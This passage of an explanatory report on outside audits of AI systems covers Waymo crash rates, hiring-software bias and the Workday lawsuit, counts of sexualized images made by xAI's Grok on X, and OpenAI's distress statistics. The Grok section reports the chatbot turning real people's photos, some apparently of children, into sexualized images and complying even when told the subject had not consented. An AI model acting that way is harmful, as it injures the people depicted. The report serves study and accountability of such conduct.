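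An outsider can check the list of crashes against NHTSA's file, and Waymo risks large fines if it leaves a crash out of that file. The crash narratives are also public, though Waymo writes them. The mileage is harder to verify. California requires companies to report the miles they drive when testing on its roads. Based on those reports, EVXL wrote that Waymo had recorded more than 13 million test miles there before it got its commercial permit, and that Tesla had recorded 562 since 2016. But those figures also come from the companies, and peer reviewers assess a study's method but don't check the mileage against the cars' odometers.

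A modest error in Waymo's mileage would hardly change a reduction as large as 95 percent. Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be one-twentieth of the human rate, so it would be no safer than a human driver only if it had overstated its mileage twentyfold. If it had overstated its mileage by a quarter, the reduction would still be about 94 percent. The human benchmark leaves more room for error because it depends on which drivers, roads and times of day are chosen for comparison. If the true human rate were half of what Waymo assumed, the reduction would be 90 percent. Looking only at serious crashes also avoids much of the counting problem in the Austin example, since police record most crashes that badly injure someone, whether a person or software was driving.

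Serious crashes are rare, however, so estimates based on them are uncertain. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet had two, the estimated reduction would be 95 percent, but the plausible range, given chance, would be 82 to 99 percent. Deaths are even rarer. Americans die in crashes at a rate of roughly one per 80 million miles, so 200 million miles of average human driving would lead to two or three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about an 8 percent chance of covering that distance without a death.

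## Hiring software: no public record of who was rejected

NHTSA's order gives outsiders a list of crashes, although Tesla redacts much of what it reports. Hiring has no such list. American employers must keep records of job applicants, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes, but no national law requires them to publish who applied, who was rejected, or whether software ranked the applicants before the decision.

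Workday, which sells recruiting software to two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is the defendant in the best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring. Employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). Because records of such decisions are unpublished, outsiders have sent employers applications from invented people, read the audits that New York City requires, gone to court for counts of companies' staff, and sued Workday itself.

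### Invented applicants

In a paired-résumé test, researchers send employers equivalent applications under randomly assigned names. They don't need the employer's records because they already know how many applications they sent and which group each applicant seemed to belong to.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method to study individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs across the country at 108 of the largest American employers, and recorded whether each employer got in touch. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points compared with a distinctively white one, or about one lost contact for every 48 applications.

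The racial gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimated its standard deviation at 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation above the average would have a gap of 4 points and one the same distance below would have almost none. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The average gap between men and women was not significant, so an audit of the whole labor market would not have detected sex discrimination, but the standard deviation across companies was even larger, at 2.7 points. Some employers favored women and others favored men, according to J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment.

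Accusing a particular company takes much more data than measuring an average across companies. If researchers sent one company 500 applications with each kind of name, and it replied to a quarter regardless of name, the measured gap in reply rates would still often be 2 or 3 percentage points by chance. Sending both kinds of application to the same vacancies reduces this noise. Among 108 companies, a few would appear to discriminate by chance alone. Kline and colleagues therefore limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong, to 5 percent. At that standard they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with about one expected to be a mistake.

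None of this identifies software as the cause. An application may first go through a form that rejects anyone without a work permit, then a program that compares the résumé with the job posting, then a recruiter who reads the top of the list. The researchers see only whether somebody eventually replies. A company with a 4-point gap could have a biased program and fair recruiters, or the reverse. The program could even be narrowing a gap that recruiters would otherwise widen. The experiment also predates the use of chatbots to read résumés. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to know which employers had switched it on, and vendors treat that as confidential.

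### Giving the résumés to a model

Researchers can also bypass the employer and give the résumés directly to a language model. In a 2025 PNAS Nexus paper, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had several leading models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned characteristics. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable white men. If an employer had accepted everyone above a certain score, the differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

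Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern the same year. They asked models whether to interview a candidate, and instructions not to discriminate seemed to work when the prompts were simple. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, favoring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

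The two results are compatible because the researchers gave the models different tasks, but it is hard to predict from either what happens at a particular employer. The second experiment shows that a few lines of company background can create a gap where a simpler test finds almost none, and outsiders don't know what instructions an employer uses. A vendor may also remove names before the model reads a résumé, combine the model's score with other scores, or show recruiters a label instead of a number. The reporters who changed one fact at a time about Rotterdam's welfare recipients avoided this problem because they had the model the city had used.

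Model tests go out of date quickly as well. By late 2026, developers had replaced most of the models in these experiments with newer ones. An employer's software may have changed too or may still run on an old model, and an applicant has no way to tell.

### Whether a false profile is a crime

Testing a job site as it really operates usually requires fake accounts, which the site's terms of service forbid. Sandvig and his colleagues worried in 2014 that such tests might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016, Sandvig, several other researchers and a news publisher sued the US government to find out. The American Civil Liberties Union represented them.

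When a federal court in Washington decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020, the remaining plaintiffs were two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. They planned to test whether hiring sites' algorithms treated people differently by race or sex by creating false profiles of job seekers and employers and posting jobs that did not exist. They argued that the First Amendment protected this research. Judge John Bates did not reach that question. He held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he dismissed the case as moot because the researchers' plans would not violate the act.

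A trial court's reading does not bind other courts, but later events support it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the relevant part of the act by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites would not by itself warrant federal charges, though a later administration could withdraw that policy. A site can still delete the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and the threat of either may be enough to stop a university or a small newsroom.

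### An audit that the employer must publish

New York City requires employers to publish statistics about their hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

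The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selected and divides by the share of the group that did best. In an invented example, a tool screens 1,800 applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Selected for an interview | 400 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
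| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests disparate impact. The rule also appears in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the New York audits. Local Law 144 requires only that the employer publish the ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75 or even 0.30.

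Because the impact ratio compares acceptances, it can make a large gap in rejections look small. If a tool passes 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the tool rejects 5 percent of men and 20 percent of women, so women are four times as likely to be rejected. The mortgage studies compared denials, so this tool would look much worse by their method.

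Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This figure can falsely reassure an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Half the men and half the women could score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1.00, while 15 percent of men and 5 percent of women reach the top tenth.

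The ratio also does not account for qualifications, so it has the same weakness as a raw gap in mortgage denials. The audits do not cover age or disability, two of the traits at issue in the lawsuit against Workday.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Even an imperfect ratio from every employer would be valuable, but few employers post one. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

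These figures don't mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider a score along with other factors can decide that the law does not cover it and post nothing.

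An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such software, uses it in a way the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The public can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers should have posted an audit.

The same discretion makes the posted audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools treat groups fairly, or that employers with lower ratios didn't post theirs. Suppose that 100 employers use similar tools and 40 of them have ratios below 0.8. If those 40 conclude, on their lawyers' advice, that the law does not apply to them, every published ratio will be above 0.8. The study doesn't show that employers did this, but it remains possible because they can decide not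 to post an audit that would embarrass them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had much the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

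The difference between one and 17 shows that the department could have found more with the evidence it had, but better reviewing will not solve the whole problem. According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so the department can't rely on complaints to find these violations. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, but to find an employer that has wrongly exempted itself, it would have to ask employers what software they use and how their recruiters use it.

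### Counting the people who got the jobs

Private American companies with at least 100 workers file an annual federal form, the EEO-1, that counts their staff by race, sex and broad job category. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission must keep each company's report confidential. But federal contractors also had to share theirs with the Labor Department, whose records are subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

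The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit that ran Reveal, requested contractors' reports for 2016 through 2020. The department released many of them, but thousands of contractors objected that the figures were confidential business information, and the center sued. In December 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the release of a test group of reports. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in July 2025.

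The contractors relied on Exemption 4, and the Argus Leader ruling had made it easier for them to show that the figures were "confidential". But the exemption protects only "commercial or financial" information, and the center won because the courts held that a count of workers by race and sex is not commercial. Reporters can use the same argument to seek some corporate records that the Argus Leader ruling seemed to protect, though it probably won't help them get the formula of a hiring program, which is plainly commercial.

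Such reports can show that a company employs few Black managers, or that its professional staff became more diverse over five years, but not why, because they contain no data on applicants. A company whose engineers are 10 percent women may be rejecting qualified women or hiring them in proportion to the few who apply. The form also has no field for hiring software.

Even a drastic change in hiring would show up slowly in staff totals. A company with 10,000 workers, 30 percent of them women, might lose 500 people a year, including 150 women, and hire 500 replacements. If new software cut the number of women hired from 150 to 75, the company would end the year with 2,925 women, and its workforce report would show a fall from 30 percent to 29.25 percent. An auditor who had the applications would see that women's chances of being hired had halved, but a few more resignations among women could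 explain the change in the staff totals.

### What Workday's accusers allege

In a lawsuit, a judge can order each side to produce records that no law makes public. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and been rejected every time.

One of the tools at issue in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting. It gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a May 2025 order in the case from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Two others, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.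 The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the software may learn to prefer applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she cited the number of rejections and their timing, including one that arrived outside business hours and less than an hour after Mobley applied. These facts made it plausible that software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications, which is all a plaintiff has to show at that stage.

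Repeated rejections are weaker as statistical evidence. Workday's 2024 figures show about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an average applicant would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offer from 100 applications. But if all 356 million applications had come from people who each sent 100, about 1,300 of those people would have been rejected every time by chance alone. The real number would be higher, because some applicants are less qualified than others or apply for harder jobs. A rejection within minutes is better evidence that no human read the application, though a simple screening question can also reject someone that quickly without any AI.

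### Who has the applicants' data

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. The group includes only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and few applicants could know whether this had happened to them. Workday had to produce a list of customers that used the HiredScore features, as Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports. The customers' names were not made public. Lin accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* that publishing even Workday's general customer list could harm the company. People who wanted to join would therefore have to type in employers' names from memory. More than 15,000 people have joined.

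The plaintiffs then asked for the records of applicants and the results of Workday's own bias tests, the two things an auditor would most want. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains the reasons.

Workday's contract gives its customers, the employers, ownership of the applicants' records, and Workday has no right to obtain the records from them on demand. Beeler therefore held that Workday did not control the records and could not be forced to produce them. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers that received subpoenas told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort this out between themselves.

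Attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday tells the public, in an "AI Fact Sheet", that it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not oblige Workday to reveal them. A vendor can thus advertise its bias tests and still withhold the results. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm defends employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct such testing. If many companies follow that advice, even people who sue will be unable to obtain the best internal evidence of bias.

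Beeler did order Workday to hand over its own EEO-1 reports and related documents from its dealings with the federal contracting office. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these records could show what it knew about disparities while using the tools. The records have the usual limits of staff totals, unless the related documents also cover applicants.

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of their own difficulties. According to the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), they received a customer list from Workday in October 2025 but had not sent any subpoenas by mid-January, two days before their main motion was due. Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could represent a group that might include hundreds of millions of people. She still postponed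 the deadline, partly because Workday had not finished producing documents.

### Workday's defense

Workday failed to get claims under California law dismissed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, Judge Lin refused to let it appeal early on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

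Recruiters may follow the advice of Workday's software, so it could affect who is rejected even if, as the company says, it is only a vendor and recruiters and managers at each employer make the decisions. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from simulated AI that favored one race. When the AI was strongly biased, participants followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. Real recruiters may behave differently, but one who never looks at applicants labeled "low" is in effect rejecting them because of the label. Only records of what recruiters saw and did would show how much Workday's labels affect rejections.

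The company also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. This is a fair objection to including someone who applied only to employers that had the features switched off. For the rest, the evidence would be in the employers' records, and the applicants could hardly have collected it themselves. The age claim has another gap, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include anyone's age and so their expert did not analyze it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused any disparity.

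In sworn statements, the plaintiffs describe applying to 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that the plaintiffs were rejected or heard nothing in both groups. But people join a lawsuit about rejection because employers rejected them, so their statements would describe the same outcomes whether or not the software made rejection more likely.

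With records of all applicants, the plaintiffs could use the same division between employers for a much better test. An analyst would measure how the gap in interview rates between groups changed at employers that switched on a feature, and compare that with the change at employers that never used it. For example, Black applicants at one employer might be 5 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get an interview before the feature was switched on, and 8 points less likely afterward. If the gap stayed at 5 points at employers that never used the feature, the extra 3 points would probably come from the software. The analyst would have to check that the employer had not changed its recruiters or job requirements at the same time.

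The test would also have to treat each feature separately. Workday stresses that two different companies built the three features, trained them on different data, and let each customer configure them. That is an argument against a single class action, but it also matters to an auditor, because an average over all three could hide one biased feature if the other two were fair.

Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. More than three and a half years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

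## Grok's images on X: measuring harm from public posts

Hiring software rejects people in private, and even a lawsuit has not produced the records. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, can answer requests in public posts. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women and some children, into sexualized images. Grok posted the images as replies, so outsiders could count them without a records request or a court order. Within a month, three organizations had published independent counts.

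### Three counts

AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates algorithms, published first, releasing *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) on January 5. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted from December 25 through January 1, without filtering by content, and used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Gemini classified 53 percent of the images as showing minimal attire, and 81 percent of those showed women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar shares, but the share in a random 100 images can easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, so the check could have caught only a large error.

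The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, both published analyses of Grok's images on January 22. The Times article, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. In the nine days from December 31, when Musk drew attention to the image feature, through January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

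CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. It combined AI classification with manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH defined sexualized images broadly, covering photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual position, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

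| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

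Engadget gives January 9 as the last day of CCDH's study, but only January 8 fits the 11 days that CCDH says it covered.

The three shares are closer than they look. If 53 percent of Bouchaud's images showed someone in minimal attire and 81 percent of those showed women, 43 percent of all images showed women in minimal attire. The Times reached 41 percent for women a week later, using different software and a somewhat different definition.

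### From 12,995 images to three million

CCDH's estimate is easy to reproduce from the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualized, and 101 of those as likely to show children.

- The share in the sample is 12,995 ÷ 20,000, or 65.0 percent.
- Grok posted about 4.62 million images in the period, and 65.0 percent of that is 3.0 million. CCDH published 3,002,712.
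- The standard error, which measures how much the share would vary from one random sample to another, is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or 0.34 percentage points.
- Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 0.66 points, or about 31,000 images.

Sampling error alone therefore leaves a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less certain because it depends on 101 images. CCDH's estimate was 23,338, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 4,500, or 19 percent, either way.

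All this assumes that the total of 4.62 million is right, which outsiders can't check against X's own records. Engadget heard that many analytics services have reliable data because they use X's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software retrieve data from the platform.

### Errors that a bigger sample can't fix

The Times classified 26 times as many images as CCDH. If it chose them at random, its margin of sampling error would be only about 6,000 images. But the two totals differ by 1.2 million. This seems to be mostly because CCDH also counted images of men and children and defined "sexual" broadly.

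Classification errors can also outweigh sampling error. Suppose, hypothetically, that CCDH's process caught 95 percent of the sexualized images but also flagged 15 percent of the others. If the true share were 62.5 percent, it would flag 65 percent of the sample. The real total would then be 2.89 million, about 116,000 below the published figure, a gap nearly four times the sampling margin. Running the same process on all 4.6 million images would eliminate the sampling error but leave the classification error unchanged.

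Classifier errors distort estimates for rare categories more. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 500 of the images that did not show a sexualized child, it would produce about 40 false cases in a sample of 20,000, compared with the 101 cases that CCDH reported. A person can remove false cases by checking the 101 images, but finding the cases that the classifier missed would mean checking the other 19,899.

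Estimates of how many images show children depend heavily on such choices. Gemini classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, which is 0.15 percent of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5 percent. Applied to 4.62 million images, the two shares would give about 7,000 and 23,000. The studies covered different days and used different definitions, so neither figure refutes the other, but the difference is far larger than CCDH's margin of sampling error.

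The choice of days matters because use of the feature changed quickly. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before December 31 and about 490,000 a day in the nine days after. An estimate for the later period based on the earlier rate would have missed more than nine-tenths of the images.

A count from a single day can also mislead. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate, the total over CCDH's 11 days would be 1.8 million, not 3 million. Perhaps Oh used a narrower definition or that day was quieter than average. Fortune (2026) compared Oh's figure with an average of 79 new undressing images an hour on five other leading deepfake sites. The comparison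 exaggerates the difference somewhat if the Grok figure includes images that were merely suggestive, but the ratio is 85 to one, so the difference would still be large without them.

The way researchers find posts can distort a percentage more than any of this. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit, collected 1,641 requests to Grok from one hour on January 7. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that 98 percent of those aimed at images of women were sexualized. But limits on X's API forced CIR to search by keyword, and a search for words typical of abusive requests will mostly find abusive requests. CIR acknowledges this selection bias. Researchers can use its data to study how people worded such requests, but not to estimate how common they were.

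### Images, requests and people

CCDH did not look at the requests behind its images. Its three million images therefore include some that Grok generated from a text description alone and, presumably, some that people made of themselves. Bouchaud has indirect evidence on consent. In a separate set of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 95 percent were replies to other posts, and in nearly all of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. But the share of the 50,000 that asked for an image may be as low as about a quarter. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later policy brief from AI Forensics, wrongly describes all 50,000 as requests for images.

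The counts also don't measure the number of victims, since users could alter one person's photograph many times. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. Nobody has published a similar figure for Grok.

Public posts also left out three kinds of evidence.

Later counts miss deleted posts. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on January 15, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. An auditor who sampled only posts still public that day could have estimated about 6,700 such images instead of 23,338. However, Engadget reports that some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X took down the posts.

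CCDH's 65 percent is a share of the images Grok posted, so it excludes requests that Grok refused. An auditor judging Grok's safeguards would also want to know how often it declined. Three million sexualized images would be 60 percent of 5 million image requests, but 30 percent if users made 10 million requests and Grok refused or ignored more than half. Requests to the Grok account were public posts, so in principle a researcher could collect them and check which ones got an image. None of the three counts included this check.

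The largest gap is Grok's own website and app, where users can make images without posting them. Like most chatbot conversations, these images are visible only to the user and the company. AI Forensics did examine 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The brief does not explain how AI Forensics selected the conversations, so they are weak evidence of what is typical.

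### Did the restrictions work?

Musk at first held users responsible, saying on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI called the problem an isolated lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Even the lowest of the estimates is hard to reconcile with an isolated lapse. Neither company answered the Times's questions.

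X made two main changes. On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate app stayed free. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also said it would block the creation of such images wherever they were illegal.

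Outside counts did show the effect on X. Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell sharply after the first change. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire dropped from about half to below 10 percent by January 13–14, though its brief does not give the number of images examined on those days.

The paywall alone probably doesn't explain that drop. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, had made 22 percent of the images before it and made virtually all afterward. If subscribers had kept asking for the same things as everyone else, the number of images would have fallen by 78 percent while the share in minimal attire stayed near half. Either X had tightened its filters before announcing the change, or subscribers were asking for different things. An auditor can't tell which from public posts, because they don't show the filters.

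Public posts also don't show any harm that moved elsewhere. On January 15, Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that people without subscriptions could still alter pictures on X by using an edit button instead of asking the Grok account. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the new curbs, and it produced sexualized images even when they warned that the person had not consented. Particle.news reports that Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

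Because the reporters made the requests themselves, they knew the total number of requests, which every count of public posts had lacked. Grok complied with 82 percent of requests in the first round and 67 percent in the second, but there were so few requests that the difference could easily be due to chance. The reporters also chose what to ask, so their results show what Grok would still do but not how often users got it to do so. To an auditor who watched only the Grok account, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

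### X's suit against the people who counted

X's terms of service prohibit scraping without its consent, even when the posts are public. Researchers can instead use the API, with the limits that CIR ran into, or go through a company with licensed access.

CCDH knew the risk, because X had been suing it since July 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) sets out X's allegations. For a report on ten accounts that Musk had reinstated, CCDH scraped their posts. It also allegedly borrowed the European Climate Foundation's login to Brandwatch, an analytics company, to search X's data. X claimed that companies stopped advertising after reading CCDH's reports, costing it at least tens of millions of dollars.

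In March 2024 the judge dismissed the case, writing that it "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He struck the contract claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly end suits aimed at speech on public issues unless the plaintiff shows a probability of winning. X also lost its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that had worried Sandvig and his colleagues a decade earlier, according to HackerNoon's *Court Strikes Breach of Contract Claims by Musk-Led X* (2024).

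Courthouse News reported that a second federal judge dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites commercially, but let X ask to amend it. The judge also remarked that X was content for others to copy its users' posts as long as it got paid.

Neither decision gives researchers a right to scrape, and CCDH needed lawyers for years to defend a few reports. X appealed, and by October 2026 the Ninth Circuit had heard arguments. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The losses X complained of came mainly from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH published, not from the copying. A platform that could show damage from the copying, such as overloaded servers, might have a stronger case.

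### Europe's right of access

European researchers have a legal right to some of this data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to let qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, use publicly accessible data to study "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure.

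Getting data that is not public takes longer. A researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, Ireland's in X's case, because X has its EU base there. The regulator checks the applicant's independence, security arrangements and need for the data, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that releasing it would endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. The EU's detailed rules for this procedure took effect only in October 2025, two months before the surge. In principle, a vetted researcher could use the procedure to ask X how many requests the Grok account refused, which cannot be learned by counting posts. But an application can take months, and most of the images in the Times's and CCDH's counts appeared in nine days.

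Even public data has been difficult to access. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was already studying nonconsensual sexual images on X, a problem that extends well beyond Grok. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X blocked the research. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission also cited X's misleading blue check marks and inadequate archive of advertisements.

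Unlike researchers, regulators can demand a company's internal records. On January 8, 2026, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and on January 26 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. French authorities had begun an investigation on January 2, the British regulator Ofcom on January 12 and California's attorney general on January 14. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

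The European investigation is also limited because, according to AI Forensics' January brief, the Digital Services Act covers Grok as a part of X but did not yet cover Grok's separate website and app. The EU's AI Act applies to the underlying model, but it mostly regulates how developers design and document such systems, not the individual images those systems produce. Researchers therefore had their strongest legal claim to data about Grok's images on X, which were already the easiest to see.

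## Chatbot conversations: when only the provider has the logs

Grok posted its images on X, where anyone could count them, but most people use chatbots in private. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, or gives women worse career advice than men, usually only the user sees it. The provider keeps a log of what each user typed, what the model answered and when, but rarely lets outsiders read it. Outsiders have to rely instead on the provider's statistics, conversations that users published or donated, tests they script themselves, and the few logs that courts have forced companies to hand over.

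### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025 the maker of ChatGPT published estimates of how many of its users are in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these rates:

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

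OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, and the two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

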